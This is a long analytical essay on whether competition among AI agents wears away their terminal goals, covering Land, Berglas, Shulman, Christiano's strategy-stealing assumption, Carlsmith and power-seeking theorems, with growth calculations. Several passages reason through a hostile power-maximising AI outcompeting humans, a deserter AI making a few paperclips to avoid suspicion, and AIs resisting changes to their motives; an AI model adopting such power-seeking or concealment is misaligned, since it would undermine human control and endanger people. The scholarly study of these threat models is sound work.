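Better technology could make agreements easier to keep. States could put money in escrow and lose it if they broke a treaty, or jointly build robots to enforce one. Assadi also describes a 2015 programming contest that shows how hard it is to trust a jointly inspected machine. Contestants had to write warhead-checking software that looked sound but contained a hidden flaw. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling fakes.

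Assadi's safeguards work against different dangers. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day, with no outside authority to enforce the rules. This worked because they all wanted to avoid overfishing, and it would have failed with a fisher who wanted only to empty the sea. A government could have stopped him by force, or the others could have ignored him if each fisher could easily have defended a separate stretch of water.

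## The argument that only instrumental drives survive, from 2008

Hanson and Bostrom worried about what long competition would do to human values, but neither denied that a highly intelligent mind could want almost anything. A few later writers came close to denying it, arguing that a mind would eventually keep only the drives Omohundro had described.

Omohundro (2007) named four drives that self-improvement brings out in a system: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. In the 2008 paper, he accepted that some exceptional systems would want to change their goals, but he expected almost all systems to protect the goal their drives serve. His critics argued that the drives would outlast the goal.

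### Nick Land's overgrown means

Land made his case in posts on his blog *Outside in*. Malcolm Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017) quotes the central passage of one post, "Against Orthogonality". Land starts from instrumental convergence, which his opponents accept, and claims that Omohundro's drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". His evidence is a generalisation about evolution: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." Hypertrophy is overgrowth, as when a muscle swells with use. Land adds that anyone who looks outside nature for a higher purpose has no prospect of finding one.

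Pollack thinks the generalisation may be true but calls the last point a statement of faith, since Land can't know that the search would fail. He also thinks Land's view of nature leaves people free to choose. If there is no purpose beyond the natural world, a man can decide to love his neighbour for any reason he likes.

The generalisation also supports less than Land claims. A means that comes to be pursued for its own sake is a terminal value, so by Land's own account nature has made many terminal values, including tastes for sugar and sex that are not on Omohundro's list. To conclude that only the listed drives are real purposes, Land has to treat the others as temporary, and their history doesn't show that they are. That history also doesn't cover machines, because a programmer can give a machine a goal that never helped any ancestor to survive.

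The case therefore depends on competition. Land considers intelligence the most important drive because a mind can use intelligence to gain more of it. A mind that serves an outside goal has to spend part of its effort on that goal, so it falls behind. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 LessWrong essay that builds on Land's posts, describes the end point of this competition as intelligence that keeps improving the conditions for further intelligence.

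In another post, "Will-to-Think", Land adds a thought experiment. Earlier writers had imagined offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill. He refuses it because he can foresee the killings and opposes them now. Land's pill makes Gandhi far more intelligent, but may change his values in ways he can't predict without taking it. Land thinks Gandhi must either trust intelligence above everything else and take the pill, or trust something else more, which Land considers self-contradictory and historically unsustainable.

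A LessWrong reader answered that Gandhi could instead look for a way to become more intelligent that puts his values at less risk, or first work out what preserving them would mean. This is a good answer to the charge of contradiction, since a person can use reason to decide how to improve his reasoning, but it doesn't address the point about history. If people who take the pill outcompete people who hesitate, hesitant people will become rare whether or not they were right. How quickly that happens depends on how much their caution slows them down, which the thought experiment doesn't specify.

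Land needs the replacement claim. His survivors still want something for its own sake, namely more intelligence.

### Berglas's paperclip-makers

In *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, Berglas argues that every agent's one ultimate goal is to exist in a competitive world. An apple tree makes juicy apples because people then look after it, which keeps its genes in existence. An AI that makes paperclips does so because its builders would otherwise turn it off. Once they lose control of it, making paperclips no longer helps it survive.

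He then imagines several superintelligent AIs that all make paperclips. One loses this goal through a random event or a programming error and falls back on the goal of existing. Because it doesn't use resources on paperclips, it gets better at existing than the others and eventually displaces them all. Later it breaks up into several competing AIs. Berglas compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. The pencil may stay up for a long time, but the slightest disturbance can knock it over, and it will never stand up again by itself.

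An AI that loses the goal of making paperclips should also lose its reason to survive, because on Omohundro's account it wanted to survive in order to make them. Berglas believes that a wish to exist underlies every other goal. One of his readers objected that the chess computer Deep Blue had no such wish, and that engineers could build an AI to do one job and then shut down. An error that erased the paperclip goal might well leave a machine that does nothing. Berglas's argument depends on a more unusual error that erases the paperclip goal and also makes survival a goal in itself.

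A more gradual version of the argument avoids this problem by assuming that the AIs differ only slightly in how much they spend on paperclips, so none has to lose the goal in one step. But selection then favours AIs that spend less on paperclips, so an AI that merely puts off making them does just as well as one that wants them less.

An AI that wants power isn't necessarily patient. One reader imagined a paperclip-maker that values one paperclip today as much as two in a hundred years, which means it discounts the future by about 0.7 per cent a year. The reader compared it with a power-seeker that values a 25 per cent chance of ultimate power today as much as a 50 per cent chance tomorrow, which means it discounts the future by half every day. The reader expected the paperclip-maker to win.

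The deserter in Berglas's story also has to survive while it is small. Another reader expected paperclip-makers to destroy AIs with competing goals early on, because this leads to more paperclips in the long run. If 999 AIs grow at 4.5 per cent a year and one deserter, starting at the same size as each of them, grows at 5 per cent, the deserter needs about 1,400 years to match the other 999 combined. For most of that time it has a small fraction of the resources, and it is the only AI making no paperclips. It could make a few to avoid suspicion, but that would reduce its advantage.

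Berglas accepts that natural selection stops if only one AI is left, but he doubts that this situation would last, because an AI's own components compete. If the AI acquires a better program for proving theorems, the old one falls out of use and in effect dies. But the AI chooses which programs to keep. If its goal is to make paperclips, it will keep whichever program helps it make more of them, just as a farmer who wants fat pigs breeds from the fattest. The components would threaten that goal only if they could spread without the AI's approval.

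People can select AI systems in the same way. A reader of another post, *Orthogonality is expensive*, suggested that selection will favor friendly systems if AI develops very slowly, people delete systems that try to do harm, and the systems are not deceiving anyone.

### Existing and wanting to exist

A reader asked Berglas whether a rock has the goal of existing. He replied that a rock is passive, but that a worm, or more precisely its genes, does have that goal, even though a worm isn't intelligent. Berglas is using "goal" to mean whatever a thing's ancestors had to do to leave copies. This is not a terminal goal, because a worm's genes don't want anything.

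Another reader's version of the conclusion does follow from the premises. It holds that, given plenty of time and no other influences, artificial agents will come to have values that help them survive and reproduce. These values are only a minimum, since people have them and also want many other things. Selection removes suicidal goals, but the goals compatible with survival don't occupy "a precise corner" of the possibilities, as a further comment put it.

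When a reader claimed that many human goals serve neither survival nor reproduction, Berglas challenged him to find one. The answers included suicide, dying for strangers and lifelong celibacy. Berglas's main response was that such behaviour is rare. He also admitted that evolutionary thinking can explain just about anything, which is a problem for his argument. One person might understand survival as living on through children, another as eternal life in heaven, and a third as a bunker full of guns and food. If all three are pursuing survival, knowing that an AI will pursue it too is little help in predicting what the AI will do.

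Berglas could be making either the loss claim or the replacement claim, depending on what he means by a goal. If an AI has the goal of existing only in the sense that an apple tree does, he is making the loss claim, and the survivors could just be following routines. If the AI plans how to survive, he is making the replacement claim. He writes that the paperclip-maker's underlying motive may not be conscious, which fits the loss claim, but he also describes AIs that want to dominate the world.

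### The cost of carrying a narrow goal

The 2026 essay makes the more limited claim that goals which work through intelligence, keep options open and enlarge an agent's model of the world have a "systematic Darwinian advantage". Its author accepts "logical orthogonality", meaning that a genius that wants only paperclips could exist, and also accepts that intelligence doesn't lead to human morality. The essay disputes "empirical orthogonality", the view that arbitrary goals would plausibly still be in charge after realistic training, self-modification and competition.

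A paperclip-maker can do science and hoard computers for now without valuing either for its own sake. The author grants this objection but thinks it leaves open whether competition selects against terminal goals. A mind's goals must also survive reflection and changes in its picture of the world. This shifts the argument from the disadvantage of acting on a goal to the disadvantage of merely holding it, and the replacement claim depends on the second disadvantage.

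According to *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a successful paperclip-maker would have to do at least five things:

- learn enough physics, biology, economics and strategy to defeat its rivals
- keep the concept of a paperclip coherent through large changes in how it understands the world
- go on treating paperclips as an end after discovering that the goal was an accident of its origins
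- resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive
- defend its future against competitors that aim directly at general ability.

Every serious competitor has to do the first and something like the last. The third takes no obvious effort, since, as one reader pointed out, people already know that their values are products of evolution and still care about them. That leaves the work of translating the goal and guarding it against change, though agents with other goals may also have to guard theirs.

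A mind that describes the world in terms of particles and fields has to translate the goal of making paperclips, because a paperclip is a human-scale idea. It needs a rule for deciding which arrangements of particles and fields are paperclips, while a rival without the goal doesn't. The author claims only that this extra work could make a paperclip-maker lose a ruthless race, not that it would fail at the translation. *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, a post the essay cites, gives a related reason why some goals are harder to hold than others. An agent is smaller than the world it lives in and has to compress that world to model it, so some concepts are too large to fit.

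Some goals might well be hard for a mind to maintain. One reader gave the example of a mind that wants to fill the universe with paperclips while believing that 4 is prime. It would have to keep that false belief out of all its engineering, which a mind that only wanted paperclips would not have to do. A mind that wants intelligence also has to decide what counts as intelligence as its understanding changes, while paperclips seem easier to recognise.

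The long-run effect depends on whether the cost grows with the agent. Suppose two agents start with equal resources, N, which grow at a rate of g a year. One of them ties up a fixed amount F in holding its goal, and this part earns nothing. After t years the two agents have

with the goal: F + (N − F) × e^(gt)

without the goal: N × e^(gt)

The ratio between them settles at (N − F)/N. If F is 1 per cent of the initial resources, the agent with the goal ends up with 49.7 per cent of the total instead of 50 per cent, however long the competition lasts.

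If keeping a terminal goal always ties up the same share of an agent's resources, a rival without the goal ends up with nearly everything. When resources return 5 per cent a year, an agent with 1 per cent tied up grows at 4.95 per cent, and its rival holds 99 per cent of the total after about 9,200 years. A single computer might need to store its definition of a paperclip only once, but colonies around many stars might each need a copy and some way to check it, so the resources needed would grow with the civilisation. The author thinks the burden is trivial on a human scale and starts to matter when the whole future is at stake, but doesn't show that it would grow in proportion to the agent's resources.

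### What people did with their evolved goals

The essay also uses human history as evidence. An alien who saw a rocket launch or the Large Hadron Collider wouldn't guess that the builders had evolved to store calories and attract mates. Even if a desire for status motivates such projects, it has also led people to study category theory, explore Antarctica and ruin their lives playing chess. The essay concludes that goals broaden as intelligence increases, so it would be odd for a vastly intelligent mind to keep a small, rigid one.

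These examples are some evidence against rigid goals, but also against a single end point. As people became more capable, they wanted more kinds of things, few of which were intelligence itself. A chess player who ruins his life over the game, for example, wants to win at chess rather than to become more intelligent. Much of this variety is only a few centuries old, so selection has had little time to act on it.

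The author predicts that the winners will devote more and more of their behaviour to improving their intelligence, because whatever else they want depends on it. This prediction is weaker than Land's conclusion, since a paperclip-maker waiting for a safe moment to make paperclips would do the same. The essay's argument that narrow goals die out depends on the replacement claim, but its prediction would also come true under the postponement claim.

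### A singleton with a foolish goal

The author regards the possibility of a singleton as the crux. A system with a foolish goal might grow fast enough to disable all its rivals, leaving no competition to remove the goal. The author replies that even a singleton must keep thinking, because repairing itself, policing its descendants and preparing for threats it can't fully model all take intelligence. In the comments, the author cites Rome and the British Empire as powers that dominated their own worlds but still couldn't escape selection.

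Both empires had rivals and neighbours beyond their borders, so they are weak evidence about a power that has none. A singleton that wants only paperclips would have an excellent reason to stay intelligent as a means of making them. Selection could start again if the singleton's parts began to compete, so the outcome depends on how well it can control them. One reader wondered whether such control is that hard, since the largest organisations on Earth seem to have controlled a growing fraction of the planet's resources over time, and a singleton expanding into space might meet similar conditions everywhere.

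### Whether anyone holds the opposing view

Some readers complained that the essay attacks a position that hardly anyone defends. One explained that the orthogonality thesis is about what a designer with a deep understanding of intelligence could build. Its strong form adds that building a mind to pursue a goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. The thesis doesn't imply that minds that develop under competition are equally likely to have any goal, an idea the reader called "trivially false".

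Defenders of the essay answered that people often use the thesis as if it did imply this. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise argues that Bostrom's arguments support the claim that intelligence and motivation could in theory vary independently, but that some people go on to assume they are almost unrelated in practice. The post warns that this assumption exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. In an informal poll quoted during the discussion, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and terminal goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. The sample is tiny, but it shows that some people misread the thesis this way.

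Other readers asked why a mind that wants intelligence should want nothing else. One gave the example of two friends who want to be friends for ever, which means that both keep growing in ways that make them good company for each other. They need more intelligence to do this, but they also want the friendship. There are also endless ways to become more intelligent, such as studying any of countless branches of mathematics, and a mind that wants only intelligence may not be able to choose among them. If several are equally useful, the mind could use another goal to choose without slowing its growth.

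A reader sympathetic to Land conceded that the drive to think doesn't have to be terminal. On this interpretation, Land's argument requires only that no other goal overrides that drive. Many terminal goals are compatible with this, as long as pursuing them never requires less thinking while the competition lasts.

### Ants and clever minds

Competition might also favour less intelligent agents. A comment on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* gives the example of ants, which are very successful because they are well adapted to their particular surroundings. Small programs could copy themselves using almost no resources and take useful mechanisms from their competitors much more reliably than DNA allows. Huge numbers of these fast-changing programs might beat a few very intelligent agents.

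The author replied that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that if they were, people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. This is a fair point about ants, but it leaves the question open for programs that adapt within hours.

Another critic pointed out that thinking uses energy, so selection should remove any intelligence that doesn't earn back its cost. For example, let I be an agent's intelligence, and suppose that its resources grow each year by this percentage:

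6 × √I − I

The first term is the resources that intelligence brings in, with each extra unit adding less than the one before. The second is the resources used to run it. Growth is highest when I = 9, at 9 per cent a year. An agent that wants intelligence for its own sake might build up to I = 16, where it grows at only 8 per cent. If it started with the same resources as a rival that stopped at 9, it would have 1 per cent of their combined resources after about 460 years. In these conditions, having intelligence as a terminal goal slows growth, so selection works against it as it would against a terminal goal of making paperclips.

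Defenders of the essay replied that intelligence gains resources as well as using them, and that the species that thinks most now controls most of Earth's resources. In a war in space, having more simple probes might not make up for bad strategy. Human history is good evidence that extra intelligence has helped so far, because it has repeatedly given people access to new sources of energy and materials. Once technology has stopped improving, as Hanson's model assumes, there may be no new sources to find. The critic thought the winners could then be the least intelligent machines able to copy themselves across space. These would resemble Carlsmith's locusts, and the competition Land describes would have produced minds with very little intelligence.

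### Looking for the cost

The 2026 author lists five observations that would count against the essay:

- Increasingly capable models perfectly preserve their literal training targets while their understanding of the world changes greatly.
- Self-modifying systems protect arbitrary inherited goals and don't drift towards keeping more options open in general.
- In complex environments, agents that optimise for intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow goals.
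- Reflection tends not to unsettle narrow goals in people or AIs.
- A singleton locks in a narrow goal before selection can act on it.

The second would be hard to recognise because almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep its options open, so an observer might mistake good planning for drift. The third comes closest to testing the selection argument, though an agent that optimised for intelligence could also lose because it put too many resources into thinking. A reader who thought the essay sounded right still had trouble making its claim concrete enough to bet on.

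Neither Berglas nor the 2026 essay gives a figure for how much of a disadvantage it is to hold a goal. Lenski's bacteria benefited from losing the ability to use ribose, but keeping most other unused functions put them at very little disadvantage. They offer only a rough comparison, because a gene for digesting sugar is not much like a goal that guides a planner.

An experimenter could directly measure how much holding a narrow goal slows an agent's growth. Two equally able agents would get the same resources, one with a narrow goal to pursue after the contest and the other with growth as its only goal. Neither would use resources to make paperclips during the contest, so a persistent gap in their growth would reflect the effect of holding the narrow goal. The experimenter would then have to repeat the contest with larger agents to see whether the gap shrinks.

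## Whether an agent with a terminal goal can copy the winning strategy, from 2012

The agents in that experiment would put off making paperclips until the contest was over. The main reply to the selection argument is that far-sighted agents would do this anyway. They would compete exactly as a power-maximiser does and pursue their terminal goals later, so they would never fall behind.

Carl Shulman made this case in 2012, in response to Hanson's model of a race for empty stars. He imagined two civilisations that start spreading from nearby stars at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives. The Locusts, a name Carlsmith later used too, want only to expand as fast as they can. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could keep up by expanding at close to top speed until they reached the most distant galaxies within range, and only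 then using their resources to make people happy.

The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry instructions to do this. Shulman estimated that the instructions might add only a billionth to the technical and navigational data a probe needs anyway. Because data makes up little of a probe's mass, the extra instructions might slow it by only a trillionth. The Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind while the Locusts travelled 10 billion light years. If the two started 10 light years apart, the Locusts would have to travel about 10 trillion light years to make up that distance, and the expansion of the universe puts everything beyond a few billion light years out of reach. These figures are guesses, but the delay could be several hundred times longer without changing the outcome.

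Speed also uses up resources. Locusts would burn a whole galaxy to travel slightly faster, and Eudaimonians would too if this won them more than one galaxy that they would otherwise lose. A small gain in speed could win hundreds of galaxies when a million lie ahead. Once only 50 are left, it might win less than one, and only the Locusts would go on burning galaxies, but by then there is little left to win.

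Hanson agreed, as long as the Eudaimonians were patient enough to compete as aggressively as everyone else and to wait to use a star system until it was too far behind the frontier to matter. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

### Selection for patience

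Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, applied the same reasoning to evolution in general. He disputed the common assumption that natural selection favours selfishness, because anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to survive and gather resources, whatever they want the future to contain. If he wanted a universe full of happy people and a rival wanted one full of copies of himself, Christiano would first gather resources too, or join with others to stop the rival, and only later use his share to make people happy.

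Animals and organisations that value expansion for its own sake have nevertheless tended to expand the most. Christiano's explanation is that animals don't plan backwards from a distant result, so a goal with benefits only in the far future doesn't help them. Organisations that want to expand only as a means to something else find it hard to do so without compromising their values. He expects selection to stop favouring some values over others once there are agents that can plan over very long periods and build successors that share their aims.

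Selection would still favour patience, as it does in the market models. Christiano expects the most influential people in a thousand years to be those who care today about what happens then, while preferences about one's own life disappear. So on his account competition removes some terminal goals, such as wanting to go sailing this summer, which can't be put off for a thousand years.

*Should we expect the future to be good?*, a critique of Christiano's essay, points out that fanatics can be patient too. In its example, people with humane long-term values start at 1 per cent of the population and fanatics at 0.2 per cent, while the rest care only about the near future. If the humane group grows at a rate of 1.5 per period, the fanatics at 1.8 and the rest at 1, the humane group rises to about 20 per cent and then shrinks as the fanatics take over. This counts against Christiano's optimism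 but not against his claim about selection, because the fanatics also have terminal goals and keep them.

The critique's other objection does concern selection. People who care about the distant future also have more reason to worry about getting it wrong, so they may hesitate to do anything drastic. Someone who cares only about the next few years may reshape an institution to suit himself and influence later centuries more than they do.

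One of Christiano's readers raised the related worry that the first agents able to keep stable long-term goals might be too inefficient to survive competition with other designs. Christiano thought that a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it first won an irreversible victory, such as by killing everyone else. This exception is large because an agent that loses early can't use its patience.

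### Adding one more goal to a plan

A power-maximiser might still have an advantage if wanting resources as an end made an agent better at getting them. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* gives reasons to think it wouldn't. An agent that wants to make paperclips needs matter. To find it, the agent has to explore, which means building probes, which in turn means laying rails for carts of titanium and, at some point, pushing a lever. Each step has to serve the larger aims without undermining them. An agent that only wants to hoard resources has almost the same chain of aims, minus the paperclips. Both agents have to work out how to build probes and factories, which takes nearly all the thinking.

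The article compares this with chess. The best programs look for the move that gives the best chance of winning, and defend the queen when that helps. They don't have one part that always defends the queen and another that fights for the centre.

Checking each step against the final goal may use some resources. For example, an agent that wants people to flourish might have to make sure that none of the programs it runs along the way is sentient. Suppose this adds 5 per cent to its computing. Arbital replies that the agent should accept the extra computing, because a helper that used less but never gave back the resources it gathered would be useless to it.

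This explains why the agent wouldn't build a hoarder, but not how it would survive competition with one. If computing were the agent's only expense, using 5 per cent more of it would reduce a 5 per cent return to about 4.76 per cent. A hoarder that started with the same resources would have 1,000 times as much as the agent after about 2,900 years.

### What complete convergence would imply

Land and Berglas start from the claim that survival and resources help with nearly every goal. The more widely this holds, the more alike agents with different goals will behave while they compete. Selection acts on differences in behaviour, so it couldn't favour any goal if every goal led to the same behaviour. The selection argument therefore works only if growth is useful for nearly every goal and agents with terminal goals still pursue it less hard than other agents do.

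Suppose three agents start with equal resources that return 5 per cent a year, compounded continuously. One is a power-maximiser and reinvests everything. Another wants to build homes, and spends a tenth of its return on them each year, so it grows at 4.5 per cent. The third wants homes just as much but reinvests everything until the competition is over. The time it takes the power-maximiser to get 1,000 times as rich as the agent that builds as it goes is

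ln(1,000) / (0.05 − 0.045) = about 1,400 years

The agent that waits is as rich as the power-maximiser after 1,400 years, and would still be after a million. Competition has removed an impatient way of pursuing homes, but not the goal itself.

### When it pays to wait

An agent will not wait just because waiting would help it survive. It has to prefer the later result by its own standards. Let r be the yearly return on resources and d the rate at which the agent discounts the future. One unit of resources kept for t years grows to e^(rt) units, and the agent values each of those at e^(−dt) of a unit today. A unit kept is therefore worth

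e^((r − d)t)

units now, which is more than one whenever r is greater than d. With a return of 5 per cent and a discount rate of 3 per cent, an agent that keeps enough for one home could build 148 homes in a century, and it values those as much as about seven today. If its discount rate were 7 per cent, the 148 homes would be worth only about a seventh of a home, and it would build at once. A risk of losing everything has the same effect as a higher discount rate. If an agent with a discount rate of 3 per cent also has a 3 per cent chance each year that someone will take all it owns, it should stop waiting.

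This rule assumes that the thousandth home matters as much to the agent as the first. If each further home matters less, the agent will build some now even when the return is well above its discount rate. With logarithmic utility, it spends a share of its wealth each year equal to its discount rate. The agent that builds as it goes behaves exactly like one with logarithmic utility and a discount rate of half a per cent. That rate is very low by human standards, but the agent still falls behind by 1,000 to 1.

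Some values can't be postponed. One of Carlsmith's readers distinguished values that are goals for how the world should turn out, such as a utilitarian's or a paperclip-maker's, from values that are ways of living, such as the customs of a traditional culture. An agent can pursue the first kind by almost any route. But a monk who values a life of prayer can't spend a thousand years conquering his neighbours and pray afterwards, because he would have given up the life he values. The postponement reply therefore works much better for goals about distant outcomes than for ways of living.

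### A competition that never ends

If the return stays above the discount rate forever, an agent that values every home equally always does better by waiting another year to build. But if it waits every year, it never builds anything, which is the worst plan of all. Its goal then affects only how it would respond to an offer of peace.

The agent doesn't have to choose between building nothing and falling hopelessly behind. If it spends a share s(t) of its wealth in year t, its wealth relative to a power-maximiser's is

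exp(−(the sum of s(t) over all the years so far))

The agent keeps a positive share for ever as long as that sum stays below some limit. Suppose it spends 0.1 per cent of its wealth a year at first and halves this rate every century. The sum never exceeds about 0.144, so the agent always has at least 86 per cent as much wealth as the power-maximiser. Its wealth grows nearly 150-fold each century while the rate halves, so the amount it spends on homes grows about 70-fold.

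The postponement claim, that competition never leaves anything to spend, is therefore too strong when agents compete only on growth. An agent can keep spending more and more on its goal forever if it spends a small enough share. This is no longer true if a lead of about 16 per cent lets a rival conquer the agent, or if growth eventually stops and the agent has to put everything into defence.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

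Christiano gave the reply its present name in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He took the term from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra mark never hurts the player who made it. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, ignore it, and then follow that strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists.

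In Christiano's version, people compete with AI systems that have goals of their own. Suppose people control 99 per cent of the world's resources, with help from their own AI systems, and a hostile AI controls 1 per cent. If people divide into 99 equal groups and each group copies the hostile AI's strategy, each should do as well as the AI on average. People would then keep about 99 per cent of the resources. They don't need to know yet what they ultimately want. Christiano assumes that any good plan for achieving a particular long-term goal can be turned into a plan for gaining influence that is useful for many goals.

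People could leave the competing to machines. Carlsmith gives the example of a parent who hires a security guard to protect her children. The guard does the work, but the work serves the parent's values. Carlsmith is sure that human workers will eventually be unable to compete with AI, but he says human values could keep as much influence as before if the AI workers acted on them.

The proof about noughts and crosses works because both players can make the same moves and one player's gain is always the other's loss. Neither condition has to hold outside a game. One of Christiano's readers gave an example of how much can change when both players can lose at once. Players A and B take one turn each, starting with A. Each can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives them a 60 per cent chance of winning and otherwise ruins both. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning. Both value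 their own victory at 3 and ruin at 0, but A values a victory for B at 2, while B values a victory for A at 0.

If A passes, B will press the button, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than the 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from passing. A can work this out in advance and has these options:

- pass, and let B press: 0.6 × 2 = 1.2
- press: 0.6 × 3 = 1.8
- surrender: 2

A could have made the same moves as B, but it surrenders because it prefers B's victory to ruin. A power-maximiser could win in the same way against rivals who want a planet to survive, if it would rather risk destroying the planet than share it.

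A competitor also has to understand a strategy to copy it, and another reader doubted that people could understand the plans of a much cleverer AI. There may not be one best strategy to copy. Carlsmith notes that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

### Strategies that an agent can't or won't copy

Christiano listed several ways his assumption could fail. The most obvious is that people may be unable to make AI systems work for them as effectively as a hostile AI works for itself. He also listed human fragility, changes in values over generations, persuasion, bargains whose outcome depends on what each side wants, and recklessness. Carlsmith added several more in a 2025 talk, and thinks the assumption may well be false in important ways.

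His main example is a power-maximiser that burns galaxies for speed. An agent that wants to build homes can copy this strategy only up to a point without giving up its goal. Shulman's calculation limits this problem to the end of the race, when burning one galaxy no longer gains more than one in return. But the calculation assumes that the race ends and that the power-maximisers can't then take what the home-builders have kept.

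Moral rules are a more familiar disadvantage, since a paperclip-maker may be willing to lie, cheat and steal when good agents aren't. The size of the disadvantage depends partly on what others can observe, because people prefer to deal with someone who visibly can't bring himself to cheat. But the rule against cheating may not help in this way against an enemy that doesn't need partners.

A winning strategy may also be bad by an agent's own standards. Suppose the fastest way to build probes is to create workers who suffer. A paperclip-maker loses nothing by using them, because their suffering doesn't affect the number of paperclips. An agent that wants to prevent suffering would have to produce what it most wants to avoid, perhaps for thousands of years, in the hope of making up for it later. Tyranny may be another such strategy. Carlsmith observes that people take comfort from the success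 of liberal democracies, but that this record covers only about a hundred years and a small part of the range of possible political systems.

Some agents have to protect something fragile. If one side cares about biological humans and the other doesn't, only the other side can usefully threaten to release a deadly virus. The side with the humans has to spend resources on vaccines, sealed buildings and constant vigilance that its rival can spend on growth. Unlike the single set of instructions on Shulman's probes, this protection needs resources continually, and the amount would rise with the number of people to protect.

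An agent that doesn't care what its successors want saves the resources that others use to check them. Some values may also be easier to spread by persuasion than others, whether or not they are better. Agents that think less about whether they are making a mistake may move first. If the first probes to leave get the most space, people who wait to work out what they want may find little left.

Carlsmith admits his argument has an unfair advantage, because he can choose a rival with any possible values. A rival may have its own moral rules or something fragile to protect. The strategy-stealing assumption holds against every possible rival only if no conceivable set of values has any advantage, which would be very surprising. The selection argument depends on the narrower question of whether competition among the agents that actually exist will produce a rival with the right advantage, which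 the list of failures can't settle.

### How often different goals lead to the same strategy

Instrumental convergence has limits besides scruples and fragile dependants. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) examines these limits with decision trees, diagrams of the choices and chance events ahead of an agent. Each plan gives the agent a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. On Tarsney's simplest definition, one position gives more power than another if it offers every set of probabilities that the other does and at least one more.

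He then considers an agent with a goal drawn at random from a distribution that favours no outcome. He proves that, between two such positions, this agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful one. If the more powerful position widens its options in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Survival usually fits this description, because a living agent can get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing.

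Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney's ranking can fail in such cases. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. A veto lets an agent rule out one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. A boost lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 25 per cent, leaving each of the others at 8.3 per cent. An agent that finds one outcome terrible and the others equally good prefers the veto, which guarantees a good result, while the boost gives it a 91.7 per cent chance of one. An agent that wants only one of the ten prefers the boost, which gives it a 25 per cent chance instead of 11.1 per cent. Tarsney proves that, without some information about an agent's goals, no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which one it will choose.

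Agents with different goals may gather different kinds of power, and selection can favour whichever kind leads to faster growth. For example, agents that mainly want to avoid the worst outcomes might put their resources into shelters, while agents that need one particular outcome might put theirs into long shots.

On Tarsney's account, convergence is strongest when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because being able to bring about any outcome is useful for any goal. In a world of many powers, where seeking more power is dangerous and means giving up things like a quiet private life, convergence may help very little in predicting what agents do. This is a problem for the postponement reply, because the selection argument is about a long competition among many powers, where agents with different goals are least likely to behave alike.

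In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow also considers agents with randomly chosen desires. He finds that they lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping the desires they have. The philosopher David Thorstad, summarising Gallow's results, adds a tendency to keep options open, but the results don't include a general tendency to seek power.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes the claim that something would help with many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue it. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and the welfare of others. He objects that theorems about power-seeking often leave out agents with such moral motives, and so can't show that AI systems will seize power from humanity.

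Thorstad's distinction has a less comforting consequence for selection. If power helps with nearly everything and most agents refuse to do what it takes to get it, the agents who will do it have an advantage that the others choose not to copy. Thorstad's refusal to rob the bank is good evidence that he isn't a power-maximiser, but a power-maximiser willing to rob it could get ahead of him.

Sharadin raises another difficulty in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that Bostrom's version of the thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. One candidate is raising the probability of success, which fits a paperclip-maker reasonably well but fits the monk's life of prayer much less well.

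Some agents can still copy a power-maximiser completely. An agent can do so if its goal concerns the distant future, more is always better by its standards, it has few scruples about means and it doesn't depend on anything fragile. A utilitarian who will do anything for a happier universe comes close. If competition is as severe as the selection argument assumes, goals of this type should become more common and others rarer, but the survivors would still have terminal goals.

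### Defence and the speed of light

How long an agent has to wait depends on whether it can hold what it has. If defence takes far fewer resources than attack, the agent can settle a region, set aside a small part of its resources for protection, and start building homes. Those homes are safe even if a neighbouring power-maximiser keeps growing and the agent's share of all resources shrinks.

One of Carlsmith's readers put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80 per cent. Everything in space is far away and takes a lot of resources to reach quickly, so an attacker would have to send far more than the defender needs to keep. On this view, leaving power-maximisers entirely alone would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value on average. The same reader saw a serious difficulty in that the most efficient large structures in space may be easy targets because they can't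 dodge. Attackers might also be able to blow up stars or set off some other chain reaction that destroys far more than they could capture.

Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people are about space warfare. If attack has the advantage, everyone has to keep building weapons, and a power-maximiser that wants a large arsenal for its own sake won't agree to stop. Agents with other goals would then have to put off pursuing them for as long as the power-maximiser existed.

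Another hope is that all serious competitors will end up moving at nearly the same speed, because nobody can travel faster than light and getting closer to that limit takes far more energy. A probe at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light needs about 3.5 times as much energy as one at 99 per cent, but is only 0.9 per cent faster.

That gap still matters. If the faster side started 10 light years behind, it would catch up in about 1,100 years. Over a billion light years, it would arrive about nine million years earlier. So the speed limit protects slower settlers only if the gap is much smaller than this, as Shulman assumed.

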